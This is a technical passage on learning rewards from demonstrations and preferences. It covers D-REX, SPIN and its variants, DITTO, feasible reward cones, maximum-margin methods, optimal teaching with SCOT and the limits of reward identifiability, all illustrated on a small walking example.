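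This also assumes that the demonstration is at least as good as any trajectory the learner samples. When a sampled trajectory is better, the preference favors the worse of the two.

### D-REX: making trajectories worse on purpose

Brown and colleagues' method, D-REX, avoids assuming that the demonstrator is optimal. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions. It then runs the copy at several noise levels ε, where ε is the chance of taking a random action at each step, and ranks every run with less noise above every run with more. A neural network learns a reward for each state, and R̂(τ) is the sum of those rewards along a trajectory. The loss is the average over ranked pairs of

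−log [ exp(R̂(τ⁺)) / (exp(R̂(τ⁺)) + exp(R̂(τ⁻))) ],

where τ⁺ is the run with less noise. This is a softmax choice between two trajectories with β = 1. Finally, ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for the learned reward. Because the ranking records only which direction is worse, the learned reward can favour behaviour better than anything in the demonstrations.

On the walk, a copy of our demonstrator has an average return of −4 without noise, −5.5 at ε = 0.5 and −6.5 at ε = 1, so the ranking is right on average. But if we draw one run at ε = 0.5 and one at ε = 1, the noisier run is strictly better in 21 per cent of pairs and equally good in another 25 per cent. Such errors tend to cancel over many pairs, but a learner that turned each pair into a hard constraint would soon rule out the true weights.

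Brown and colleagues justify the ranking by counting mistakes. If the copy takes the best action with probability c, and there are A actions, its chance of a mistake at each step is

(1 − c)(1 − ε) + ε(A − 1)/A.

This rises with ε only if c is above 1/A, that is, if the copy does better than random choice. The argument treats the states as independent and all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that the demonstrator always takes Direct, and that the copy chooses at random at B, where it has no data. Under the true weights, random walking is better than always taking Direct, and noise raises the average return from −7 to −6.5. D-REX would then rank the runs in exactly the wrong order and learn a reward that favours the mud.

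The experiments used demonstrations from partly trained game-playing and simulated robot agents. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, by 77 per cent on a hopping robot and 418 per cent on a running one. Across the Atari games it gained 39 per cent on average, excluding Q*bert, where it exploited a known loophole for nearly unlimited points. These figures are from the best of three training runs, judged by the true reward, which a practitioner would not have. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5, while the demonstrations averaged 3.7 and the best reached 14.0.

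Brown and colleagues also plotted true returns against noise and found that returns fell almost steadily as noise increased in these tasks. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this pattern may not hold in more complex domains. A practitioner who doesn't know the reward can test for it by showing someone a few runs from each noise level and asking which are better.

### SPIN: the model's own answers as the losing side

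Language models meet the three conditions unusually well. The prompt is the start state, so two answers to the same prompt share a start. Each new word is added to the existing text, so transitions are deterministic. An answer normally runs to its end. If a demonstrated answer is the best possible, it is at least as good as every other answer to that prompt, and the model can generate the others.

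*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called SPIN. In each round, the previous round's model, pₜ, generates an answer y′ to every prompt x in a set of demonstrations. SPIN then trains the new model p to prefer the demonstrated answer y over y′.

No separate reward network is necessary. Suppose a model maximises a reward r minus λ times its KL divergence from pₜ. The best model is then proportional to pₜ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ). Solving for the reward gives λ log(p(y|x)/pₜ(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when both answers have the same prompt. The loss is

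log(1 + exp(−d)), where d = λ log(p(y|x)/pₜ(y|x)) − λ log(p(y′|x)/pₜ(y′|x)).

This is the D-REX loss with a log-ratio in place of the summed reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, uses the same formula, but it needs people or other models to rank the pairs, and SPIN does not.

SPIN started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on the demonstrations, and raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 using 50,000 prompts. The gains shrank from round to round. The demonstrations came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that OpenAI's models generated, although Chen and colleagues describe them as human. The demonstrator was probably stronger than the learner, which made the assumed preference right more often than not.

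Chen and colleagues prove that training settles only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations, and they acknowledge that this limits performance. Training can also make a model worse if it already performs better than the demonstrator, because the loss raises the probability of any answer that is rarer in the model than in the data, good or bad. With the loss above, an exact update makes the new model proportional to pₜ × (p_data/pₜ)^(1/λ), where p_data is the distribution of the demonstrations. Suppose S is a prompt and the routes are answers, and the demonstrator takes Round-Continue 90 per cent of the time and Round-Loop 10 per cent, while the model already takes Loop only 2 per cent of the time. With λ = 1, the update raises Loop to 10 per cent. With λ = 0.5, it overshoots to 38 per cent.

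### Repairs to SPIN

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, start from the case where the model's answer is identical to the demonstration. Then d is zero whatever the new model does, so the loss is constant and its gradient is zero. They also found that SPIN can give the demonstration a higher reward than the model's answer while leaving it less probable, because the reward depends on the ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's. This happened in nearly half of their samples.

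Their method, T-SPIN, drops the ratio and adds an answer y₀ from the model as it was before any self-play. With ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)), the loss is

ℓ(α log p(y|x) − α log p(y′|x)) + κ ℓ(α log p(y′|x) − α log p(y₀|x)),

where they set α to 1 and κ to 0.1 after the first round. Over ten tasks, SPIN's average peaked at 41.14 in the third round and had fallen to 40.62 by the fifth, while T-SPIN reached 43.47. Ordinary fine-tuning on four times as many demonstrations reached 42.01. The second term of the loss keeps the training stable, but it assumes that the current model is better than the original. If an early round made the model worse, that term would hold the damage in place.

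Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, take up the wrong label directly. For many prompts, they note, the demonstration may be no better than the model's answer, or partly worse. Their method, SPIF, gives every answer the reward r = b log(p(y|x)/pₜ(y|x)), where b is a scale factor, and fits it to a fixed target:

½ E[(r(y) − 1/c)²] + ½ E[(r(y′) + 1/c)²], plus a penalty on large changes from pₜ.

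E is an average over the data, and c sets the size of the targets. These targets limit the difference in reward, which SPIN can increase indefinitely.

The limit makes the error smaller but does not correct its direction. If we ignore the penalty and choose each answer's reward freely, the best reward is (1/c) · (p_data − pₜ)/(p_data + pₜ). In the Loop example, this is 0.67/c for Loop and −0.04/c for Continue, so the worse route still gets the higher reward.

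Li and colleagues compared SPIF with SPIN and with *SPACE* (2025), which uses noise-contrastive estimation to train the model to classify each answer separately as demonstrated or generated. The table shows averages over their four benchmarks after three rounds.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 63.2 | 72.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 |
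| SPIN | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 |
| SPACE | 65.7 | 64.8 | 73.6 |
| SPIF | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 |

SPIN does no better here than ordinary fine-tuning. SPIF improves the smallest model by 3.4 points and the largest, which is also the strongest, by 1.1. The gain may be smaller because the demonstrations, again UltraChat dialogues from 2023, beat a stronger model's answers less often, but a stronger model also has less room to improve on these tests.

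The wrong label is easiest to see in spreadsheet formulas, because a computer can check them. SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 give the same result. Xie (2026) points out in *FormulaSPIN* that SPIN trains the model away from the second formula when the first is the demonstration, and towards it in another example where the roles are reversed. FormulaSPIN runs both formulas and multiplies the SPIN loss by a weight. The weight is 1 if the model's formula gives a different result from the demonstration, and 0 if it fails to run or matches the demonstration exactly. If the result is the same but the formula is written differently, the weight starts low and never exceeds 0.25, so that the model still drifts towards the usual style. The method produced the exact reference formula 74.9 per cent of the time and the right result 87.1 per cent of the time, which is 6.7 and 6.0 points more than ordinary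 fine-tuning.

Running the formulas settles ties, but it cannot detect a wrong demonstration. FormulaSPIN treats the demonstrated formula's result as correct, so if that formula is wrong and the model's is right, the model's formula gets the full penalty.

### DITTO: ranking the model's own history

The assumption that the demonstration is better than the model's answers is easiest to accept when the task is to write like a particular person. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) uses fewer than ten demonstrations from one person, such as emails they wrote or edited. After a little ordinary fine-tuning, its method, DITTO, repeatedly samples answers from the current model. It ranks demonstrations above all the sampled answers, and answers from later versions of the model above those from earlier ones. It trains on pairs from this ranking with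 the same loss as SPIN, except that the model in the denominators is always the one produced by the initial fine-tuning. Of the pairs, 70 per cent compare a demonstration with an answer from the latest model, 20 per cent compare a demonstration with an answer from an earlier model, and 10 per cent compare an answer from a later model with one from an earlier model.

Shaikh and colleagues claim only that an expert's answers are better on average than those of any other policy, not that each one is better than every sampled answer. They do not guarantee that later versions of the model are better than earlier ones. In their tests, the win rate fell by 3.4 per cent at the second iteration, and performance fell again after more than six iterations.

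Given seven texts from each of 20 authors, DITTO won 77 per cent of comparisons against other methods, with GPT-4 judging which text sounded more like the author. In a study with 16 people who judged emails for their own tasks, it won 69 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning and 52 per cent for GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt. The second result deserves more weight because the judges were the people whose preferences the model was supposed to learn.

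DITTO's win rate depends on the choice of losing answers. On one of the two collections of texts, it was 70.1 per cent with the full method, 63.6 without comparisons between demonstrations and earlier models, and 57.3 when all the losing answers came from the initial model. When the model in the denominators changed every round, as it does in SPIN, the win rate fell to 45.8, probably because of overfitting to the few demonstrations.

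### Finding out when the alternative is better

SPIN and DITTO always rank the demonstration above the alternatives, so their training data contain no evidence that it was ever the worse option. The preferences inferred from a consistently bad demonstrator can also be consistent with each other. If someone always walks by Round and Loop, the three preferences fit a person who enjoys walking, and nothing in the data indicates that they are wrong.

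Evidence of how often the automatic labels are wrong has to come from another source, but even a small amount helps a lot. A practitioner can take a sample of pairs, hide which trajectory is the demonstration, and ask someone who knows the task which is better. Suppose the judges prefer the alternative in a fifth of the pairs. If the demonstrations are similar to one another, and so are the alternatives, a two-option softmax with β = 1 trained on these judgements converges to a difference in return of log(80/20), or about 1.4, in favour of the demonstrations. With the automatic labels, which always mark the demonstration as better, training on the same loss increases the difference for as long as it continues.

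## Solving the constraints when the reward is linear

A learner that treats its preferences as correct has to find weights that satisfy all of them. With a linear reward, each preference is an inequality w·d ≥ 0, where d is the preferred trajectory's feature counts minus the alternative's. The weights for which w·d is exactly 0 form a line through the origin if there are two features, and a plane through the origin if there are three. The weights that satisfy the preference lie on this boundary or on one side of it, and together they form a half-space.

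The feasible weights lie where all the half-spaces overlap. This region is a cone, because multiplying w by a positive number doesn't affect any of the inequalities. It is also convex, so the average of two feasible rewards is feasible too.

### The wedge of feasible weights

On the walk, the three differences (2,−1), (1,−1) and (−2,0) require w₁ ≤ 0 and w₂ ≤ 2w₁, where w₁ is the weight on steps and w₂ the weight on mud. With w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical axis, the feasible weights form a narrow wedge below the origin. One edge runs along (0,−1), where steps carry no penalty, and the other runs along (−1,−2), where the penalty for a mud cell is twice the penalty for a step.

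The cosine of the angle between the edges is 2/√5, so the wedge spans 26.6 degrees, or 7.4 per cent of all directions. The true weights (−1,−5) lie inside it, but the rival weights (−1,−1) don't, because 2 × (−1) − (−1) = −1.

The second difference, (1,−1), adds nothing. Someone who dislikes walking but accepts two extra steps to avoid mud at S will certainly accept one extra step to avoid it at B. A linear programme, which minimises or maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, can find such redundancies automatically. The learner removes one constraint and asks for the smallest value of w·d that the others allow. For (1,−1), that quantity is

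w₁ − w₂ = (2w₁ − w₂) + ½(−2w₁).

The remaining constraints make both terms on the right at least 0, so the smallest value is 0 and the constraint is redundant. If the learner removes (2,−1) instead, the rival weights satisfy the other two constraints but give −1 for (2,−1). So (2,−1) has to stay, and so does (−2,0).

Brown and Niekum go through the list once and delete each redundant constraint as soon as they find it. If they tested every constraint before deleting any, they would lose both copies of a duplicated constraint, because each copy makes the other redundant. They avoid most such cases by first scaling every d to length 1 and removing duplicates.

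### The behavioural equivalence class

We built the wedge from comparisons between whole routes. Brown and Niekum build it from single actions. They define the behavioural equivalence class (BEC) of a policy π as the set of weights under which π is optimal. Let μ_π(s,a) be the expected feature counts from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Using the condition from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, they write the BEC as all w that satisfy

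w·(μ_π(s,a) − μ_π(s,b)) ≥ 0

for every state s, every action a that π takes there, and every alternative b. The BEC of a set of demonstrations keeps only the inequalities for the recorded state-action pairs.

These inequalities are linear because μ_π follows the demonstrator's policy, which stays the same when w changes.

For the walk, the single-action comparisons give the same three differences as before. At S, Round followed by Continue has counts (4,0) and Direct has (2,1), so their difference is (2,−1). At B, the comparisons with Cut and Loop give (1,−1) and (−2,0).

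Brown and Niekum treat the linear inequality as equivalent to Q*(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,b), but the two can differ when the recording covers only some states. In that case, the linear form requires the learner to know what the person would do next, which the recording doesn't show.

A practitioner often lacks that knowledge, because an alternative action may lead to states that the demonstrator never visited, where π is unknown. This problem doesn't arise on the walk, because every alternative leads straight to the goal. Elsewhere, the practitioner can use preferences between complete trajectories, which don't require knowing π.

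The starting point also affects how much a demonstration reveals. In Brown and Niekum's example, a grid of six cells has one grey cell and a goal in the corner. With a discount factor of 0.9, the BEC of the optimal policy reduces to w_white ≤ 0 and w_grey ≤ 2.539 × w_white. The factor 2.539 is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³, the discounted count of the three white cells that replace the grey one when the agent goes around it. Their first demonstration starts where avoiding the grey cell takes no detour, so it shows only that grey is no better than white. A demonstration from the top right corner would give the whole BEC.

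The same thing happens on our walk, where a recording that starts at B gives w₁ ≤ 0 and w₂ ≤ w₁. The weights that satisfy both constraints form a 45-degree wedge, with the rival weights on its edge.

### Choosing one reward from the cone

Every reward strictly inside the wedge makes Round and then Continue the only best route, so any of them works for this walk. The choice matters if the learner later uses the reward on other maps.

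One option is to choose the centre of the cone, which is commonly defined in two ways. The circumcentre, which *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021) uses, is the axis of the narrowest round cone that contains the whole set, so it minimises the largest possible angle between the chosen reward and the true one. The incentre is the direction farthest from the boundary. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (2023) recommends the incentre because convex optimisation can find it, whereas finding the circumcentre is NP-hard. The incentre also extends to inconsistent data, which is the paper's second reason for recommending it. In two dimensions, both centres are the direction that bisects the wedge, here (−1, −4.24).

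Another option is the posterior mean. If β is infinite and the prior treats all directions as equally likely, the mean also lies along the bisector. With the same demonstration but the earlier prior, which fixed the step weight at −1 and spread the mud penalty evenly from 0 to 10, the mean is (−1,−6).

The third option is the maximum-margin reward. The margin of w is the smallest value of w·d over all the alternatives, which is the amount by which the demonstration's reward exceeds that of the best alternative. Because doubling w doubles the margin, we compare weights of length 1. An equivalent, easier problem is to find the shortest w for which every w·d is at least 1. On the walk, −2w₁ ≥ 1 means that w₁ is at most −0.5, and 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 then means that w₂ is at most −2. The shortest solution is (−0.5,−2), which is proportional to (−1,−4).

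The margin depends on how bad the alternatives are as well as on which weights are feasible. Suppose Loop took thirteen steps from B instead of five. The difference (−2,0) would become (−10,0), which rules out the same weights. But a tiny step penalty would now be enough to make Loop clearly worse, so the maximum-margin reward would change to (−1,−12), even though the person hasn't revealed any greater dislike of mud. Scaling each d to length 1 before solving avoids this and gives the incentre.

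### Why a large β leads to the maximum margin

The maximum-margin choice may look arbitrary, but it is also where the softmax likelihood ends up if we bound the length of w and let β grow. In the whole-trajectory model, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the demonstration's exponential gives

−log P(demonstration) = log(1 + Σ exp(−βw·d)), with the sum running over the alternatives.

Let m be the margin of w and K the number of alternatives. The largest term in the sum is exp(−βm), so the whole sum lies between exp(−βm) and K exp(−βm). Now take a second weight vector of the same length with a smaller margin m′. Its sum is at least exp(−βm′). The first vector therefore has the higher likelihood whenever K exp(−βm) < exp(−βm′), or

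β > ln K / (m − m′).

As β grows, any vector whose margin is a fixed amount below the maximum eventually has a lower likelihood than the maximum-margin vector, so the most likely w approaches the maximum-margin direction.

For weights of length 1 on the walk, the most likely mud penalty, relative to a step penalty of 1, is 7.3 at β = 1, 4.07 at β = 10 and 4.005 at β = 100. At β = 12 and above, (−1,−4) has a higher likelihood than the true direction (−1,−5). The length limit causes this, so it isn't evidence that the true penalty is 4. As β goes to infinity, the probability of the demonstration approaches 1 under both directions.

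In *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved the general result for classifiers by adding a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss and letting the penalty shrink to zero. This has the same effect as letting β grow, because the likelihood depends only on β times w. They extended the proof to a softmax over several classes, with separate weights for each class. A demonstrator has one w for all the options, but the argument is the same. The limit depends on how one measures the size of w. In *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*, Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004) showed that capping the sum of the absolute weights leads to the maximum margin for that measure instead.

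The result holds only if some w satisfies every inequality strictly. With a softmax over Q*, the walk gives the same limit, because inside the wedge the differences in Q* are the same three values of w·d. In larger problems the two models can lead to different directions, because the softmax over Q* compares single actions rather than whole trajectories.

Without a limit on w, gradient ascent on the walk makes the weights longer and longer. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that the direction of the weights still converges to the maximum-margin one, even though the objective has no margin term. After t steps, the weights are roughly log t times the shortest solution, plus a remainder that usually stays bounded. The alternatives with the smallest w·d determine the direction, because the exponentials of the others are far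 smaller and contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

Convergence is extremely slow. The shortest solution on the walk has length 2.06, so increasing the length of w from 20 to 100 takes roughly 10¹⁷ times as many steps. Anyone who wants the maximum-margin reward should solve for it directly. Soudry and colleagues also warn that the result is specific to gradient descent, and that an adaptive optimiser such as Adam can converge to a different direction.

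The theorems do not show that the maximum-margin reward is a good estimate. For classifiers, Rosset and colleagues noted that statistical intuition and some experiments favour keeping a penalty on the weights, although maximum-margin models often predict reasonably well.

### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, applied the margin idea to route planning for outdoor robots. They require the demonstration to beat each alternative by a margin that depends on how different the alternative is:

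w·Φ + ζ ≥ w·Φ′ + L(τ′) for every alternative trajectory τ′.

Here Φ and Φ′ are the feature counts of the demonstration and the alternative, L(τ′) is the practitioner's measure of how much the alternative differs from the demonstration, and ζ is a slack variable. The method minimises the squared length of w plus a penalty on the slack.

If L counts the states on the demonstrated route where the alternative takes a different action, every alternative on the walk has L = 1. With a heavy enough penalty on slack, the answer is again (−1,−4). For route planning, Ratliff and colleagues suggest counting the places an alternative visits that the demonstrator did not. Direct and Cut each add one mud cell, and Loop adds four dry cells if it shares none with Continue. The inequality for Loop becomes −2w₁ ≥ 4, and the solution changes to (−2,−5), a mud penalty of 2.5 per step. The choice of L therefore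 matters as much as the choice of prior does in the Bayesian approach.

The method's main practical advantage is that it doesn't require a list of the alternatives. At each update, an ordinary planner finds the trajectory with the highest value of return plus L. The learner then moves w towards the demonstration's counts and away from that trajectory's counts, and shrinks w slightly. At w = (−1,−2), with L = 1 for every alternative, Direct scores −4 + 1 = −3, Cut −4 and Loop −5, while the demonstration scores −4. The planner returns Direct, so the update adds a multiple of (2,−1) to w, which lowers the step penalty and raises the mud penalty. Any fast planner works, and Ratliff and colleagues used A*, a standard search algorithm for shortest paths.

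In one experiment, the learner trained on different example routes through the same part of a map. In a separate part of the map, it kept to the roads after one example, and after another it chose routes that seemed meant to stay out of sight.

### Feasible rewards that fail to reproduce the behaviour

The all-zero reward is the tip of every cone, so a learner that minimises the length of w subject to w·d ≥ 0 will always return it. Requiring a margin of 1 (w·d ≥ 1) excludes it. So does fixing the size of the weights, which is the approach in *Inverse Optimization* (2015). In a task that never ends, a reward that is the same in every state is just as uninformative, because every policy earns the same return. On the walk, a constant reward per step is informative because routes differ in length. A constant penalty makes Direct the best route, and the constraints exclude that penalty.

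Rewards on the edges of the cone are harder to notice. Under (0,−1), the demonstrated route is optimal, but so is Round followed by Loop. Under (−1,−2), the demonstrated route ties with Direct. An agent that plans with one of these rewards may break the tie the wrong way and lose 2 or 3 under the true weights. Random sampling almost never lands exactly on an edge, but linear-programming solvers often return corner solutions. If the mud weight is fixed at −1, the feasible step weights run from −0.5 to 0, and both ends of that range lie on edges of the cone.

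Brown and Niekum overlooked this problem when they stated that a learner loses nothing by planning with any reward in the BEC that is not constant across states. The weights (0,−1) are a counterexample, unless the learner breaks ties as the demonstrator would.

If the person takes both Continue and Loop because they really don't mind walking, the two are tied, so w₁ has to be 0 and the wedge shrinks to a line. No reward then satisfies every inequality strictly, so there is no maximum-margin solution. The learner can treat the tied pair as an equality and require a margin only for the other alternatives.

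### Checking alignment with strict inequalities

To handle edge cases, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, test whether *every* policy that is optimal under the robot's reward is also optimal under the human's, instead of whether the demonstrated policy is optimal under the robot's reward. The all-zero reward fails this test but passes the one it replaces.

Their sufficient condition uses strict inequalities. For every state, every action a that is optimal under the human's reward and every action b that is not, the robot's weights w′ must satisfy

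w′·(μ_π(s,a) − μ_π(s,b)) > 0,

where π is an optimal policy for the human. The proof has two steps. First, no single change to π improves it under w′, so π is optimal for the robot too, and its Q-values are the robot's optimal Q-values. Second, because the inequalities are strict, every action that is suboptimal for the human is also suboptimal for the robot. A robot that acts optimally under w′ will therefore never choose one.

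Once the redundant row is removed, the test for the walk is that w′₁ < 0 and w′₂ < 2w′₁. The weights (0,−1) fail the first inequality, and (−1,−2) fail the second. Ties between the human's optimal actions need no row, because the condition compares optimal actions only with suboptimal ones.

The test can reject an aligned robot when some actions are equally good for the human. Suppose the human's weights are (0,−1) and their policy chooses Continue and Loop equally often. The average count for Round is then (5,0), and its difference from Direct is (3,−1). A robot with weights (−1,−2.5) always takes Round and Continue, which is optimal for the human, but it fails the test because −3 + 2.5 is negative.

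The tester doesn't need to see the robot's weights if the robot can compare trajectories. On the walk, two questions are enough: whether the robot strictly prefers the demonstrated route to Direct, and whether it strictly prefers that route to Round and Loop. Two preference questions were also enough for one gridworld that Brown and colleagues tested, where a robot has to reach its goal without entering the water.

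This guarantee assumes that the robot optimises a linear reward with the same features as the human's. Without such an assumption, no finite number of observed actions can prove alignment, because a robot that acts at random might choose correctly every time.

When people can't state their reward, Brown and colleagues build the test from the people's preferences and allow small losses. In a driving simulation with a simulated human, one test with six questions, chosen from 100 recorded preferences, classified every reward correctly. A pilot with real human preferences reached 72 per cent accuracy. The gap suggests that inconsistent answers or missing features matter a good deal in practice.

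### Finding the fewest demonstrations

If a few constraints define the cone, a teacher needs only enough demonstrations to produce those constraints. Brown and Niekum turn this into a set-cover problem, in which one looks for the smallest collection of sets that together contain every item on a list. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works as follows:

1. Compute the optimal policy for the known reward, and its feature counts.
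2. Write down the inequalities of the policy's BEC and remove the redundant ones.
3. Generate demonstrations from each possible starting state and note which of the remaining inequalities each one yields.
4. Repeatedly choose the demonstration that yields the most inequalities not yet covered, until none are left.

On the walk, the two necessary constraints are (2,−1), which comes from the choice at S, and (−2,0), which comes from the choice at B. A trip from S yields both, so SCOT stops after one demonstration. A trip from B yields only (−2,0) and the redundant constraint (1,−1). If each demonstration were a single state-action pair, SCOT would need two demonstrations.

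Brown and Niekum compared SCOT with the volume-based teaching algorithm described earlier. They used 20 random 9 × 9 gridworlds with eight features, and each demonstration was a single state-action pair. A Bayesian IRL learner with β = 100 inferred a reward from the chosen pairs, and they checked the resulting policy against the true reward.

| Method | Pairs shown | Wrong actions | Policy loss | Time to choose pairs |
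|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 0.97 s |
| SCOT, redundant constraints kept | 66.7 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 12.4 s |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 10,291 s |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.015 | 0 s |

Removing redundant constraints cut the number of pairs by almost three quarters with hardly any effect on accuracy. The volume method stopped too early, partly because of ties and partly because random sampling estimates small volumes badly. Random pairs did better than the volume method. They led to a wrong action in a tenth of states, but those mistakes reduced the reward very little. SCOT's advantage over random pairs is therefore much larger if the learner must choose the right action in every state than if it only needs a high return.

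SCOT doesn't always find the smallest set. Brown and Niekum give its approximation guarantee as 1 − 1/e, but that is the standard guarantee for covering as many items as possible with a fixed number of sets. The guarantee for a greedy method that must cover every item with as few sets as possible is weaker and depends on how many items one set can cover. Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, prove a bound of this kind for a related learner, which copies actions using a linear score and does no planning. Finding the smallest teaching set for this learner is NP-hard, but an efficient approximation needs at most about log(A − 1) times the minimum number of demonstrations, where A is the number of actions.

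The savings can still be very large. In one of Bharti and colleagues' examples, the learner must pick the most valuable diamond from a board with six slots, and the rightmost one if several tie. There are 15,624 possible boards, but two well-chosen demonstrations are enough to teach the whole rule because the learner's score has only two features.

SCOT needs the true reward, so it can't choose demonstrations when the teacher can't state that reward. It can still be used to measure how close other methods come to the best possible choice. On 100 random 10 × 10 gridworlds, Brown and Niekum found that asking for a demonstration where the current policy might lose the most reward came close to SCOT's performance. Asking where the learner was least sure of the person's action ended up no better than asking at random.

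They also used SCOT to model a learner who knows that the demonstrator is teaching. For each candidate reward, the learner works out which demonstrations a good teacher would have chosen, and lowers the candidate's likelihood if the actual demonstrations were much more or less informative than those. In a simulated ball-sorting task with demonstrations from SCOT, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. The extra inference can mislead the learner if the demonstrator isn't teaching efficiently. For example, if someone starts the walk at B because it is closer to home, the learner may treat the absence of a demonstrated choice at S as evidence about the reward.

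## How much demonstrations settle, and when to ask for something else

A teacher who follows SCOT stops once the demonstrations have produced every constraint possible on the map. In the walk example, that still leaves a 26.6-degree wedge of possible weights. More demonstrations could narrow the wedge only if the person sometimes makes mistakes.

### Mistakes reveal the size of a value gap

We saw that a learner that knows β can work out differences in Q-value from how often a softmax demonstrator takes each action. In symbols,

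log(π(a|s) / π(b|s)) = β(Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b)).

With unlimited data, the learner can recover these differences exactly for every pair of actions in a state. Rawat and Rust point out that it can recover only the differences.

On the walk at β = 1, a person with the true weights takes Continue about 55 times as often as Cut and 7.4 times as often as Loop. The natural logs of these ratios are about 4 and 2. Loop has two more steps than Continue, so −2w₁ = 2 and the weight on steps is −1. Cut has one fewer step and one more mud cell than Continue, so w₁ − w₂ = 4 and the weight on mud is −5. Unlimited choices at B are therefore enough to determine both weights exactly.

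A perfect optimiser always takes Continue. Both ratios are then infinite, and the learner finds out only that the gaps are positive.

| Unlimited demonstrations from | What the learner finds out | Weights left on the walk |
|---|---|---|
| A softmax demonstrator with known β | The size of every value gap | (−1,−5) |
| A softmax demonstrator with unknown β | The ratios between the gaps | Positive multiples of (−1,−5) |
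| A perfect optimiser | Which actions are best | A wedge of 26.6 degrees |

Learning the sizes of the gaps takes many observations if mistakes are rare. After 1,000 visits to B at β = 1, the estimated gap between Continue and Loop has a standard error of about 0.1. At β = 5, the person takes Loop once in 22,000 visits, and the same precision takes roughly 90,000 visits. For a given gap between two actions, each observation is most informative about the gap when β makes the person pick the worse action about 8 per cent of the time.

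The sizes also depend on the noise model being right. Suppose the person takes Continue 90 per cent of the time and otherwise slips at random, taking Cut and Loop 5 per cent of the time each. A learner that assumes softmax choice will conclude that Cut and Loop are equally bad, and so that a mud cell is as bad as three steps, when the true figure is five. More data will not correct this. A learner that uses only the most frequent action, and treats it as the best one, learns no sizes, but its wedge still contains the true weights.

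The person's choices at S can reveal this error. Under the softmax over Q*, the gap at S must equal the gap for Cut minus half the gap for Loop. With β = 1, the random slips imply a gap of 2.89 for both Cut and Loop, so the gap at S should be 1.45. If the person also takes Direct 5 per cent of the time, the gap calculated from the choices at S is 2.94.

Other errors in the model leave no such trace. We saw that unlimited data from people with unusual discounting generally can't determine the best policy under ordinary discounting. Skalse and Abate show this for problems that always end, assuming only that some state is more likely after one action than after another and that the person discounts the next step by a factor other than γ.

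### Rewards that no amount of watching can tell apart

The exact answer on the walk relied on having only two features. If each action can have any reward, there are five unknown rewards. The frequencies provide only three independent numbers, one at S and two at B, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Cao and colleagues make the same count for n states with k actions each. There are nk unknown rewards and n(k − 1) independent frequencies, so n numbers remain undetermined, one for each state.

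These free numbers correspond to a change called potential shaping. Choose any number h(s) for each state, with h = 0 where the problem ends, and replace the reward by

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s), with the sum running over next states s′.

This lowers every Q-value in state s by h(s). In the Bellman equation, if V*(s′) falls by h(s′), the extra γ Σ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) in the reward cancels the discounted drop, leaving only −h(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the gaps between their Q-values and the choice probabilities stay the same.

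The converse holds too. If two rewards produce the same softmax behaviour at the same β, their Q-values in each state differ by an amount h(s) that is the same for every action. Subtracting the discounted next-state values from the Q-values then gives the formula above.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes another source of ambiguity, called S′-redistribution, for rewards that depend on the next state. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average, so demonstrations can't distinguish a ticket that pays 10 or nothing with equal odds from one that always pays 5. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that potential shaping and S′-redistribution account for all the ambiguity, whether the softmax uses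 Q* or soft Q-values.

For a perfect optimiser, the same work proves that behaviour fixes the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal, which is a much larger set. Cao and colleagues give the example of a reward that is positive for the best action in each state and zero for every other action. They allow any positive amounts, but the example is only guaranteed to work if the amounts are equal. Otherwise, a person who earns 1 per step by staying put might do better to move to a state where the best action earns 1,000.

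### When the leftover ambiguity matters

Shaping is harmless if the learner only acts on the same map, even if someone fences off a path, because the cancellation holds separately for each remaining action. It becomes a problem when an action leads somewhere new.

If B has a potential of −8, the reward for Round changes from −1 to −9, and the rewards for Continue, Cut and Loop rise by 8, to 5, 1 and 3. A person with these rewards makes every choice with the same probability as before. But if someone then opens a gate so that Round leads straight to the goal, Round is worth −1 and Direct −7 under the true reward. Under the shaped reward, Round is worth −9 and Direct is still worth −7, so a learner that used that reward would go through the mud.

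Economists usually remove this ambiguity by assuming a value for the reward of one action in each state, such as 0 for leaving. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong assumption of this kind still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but can make wrong predictions about a changed environment.

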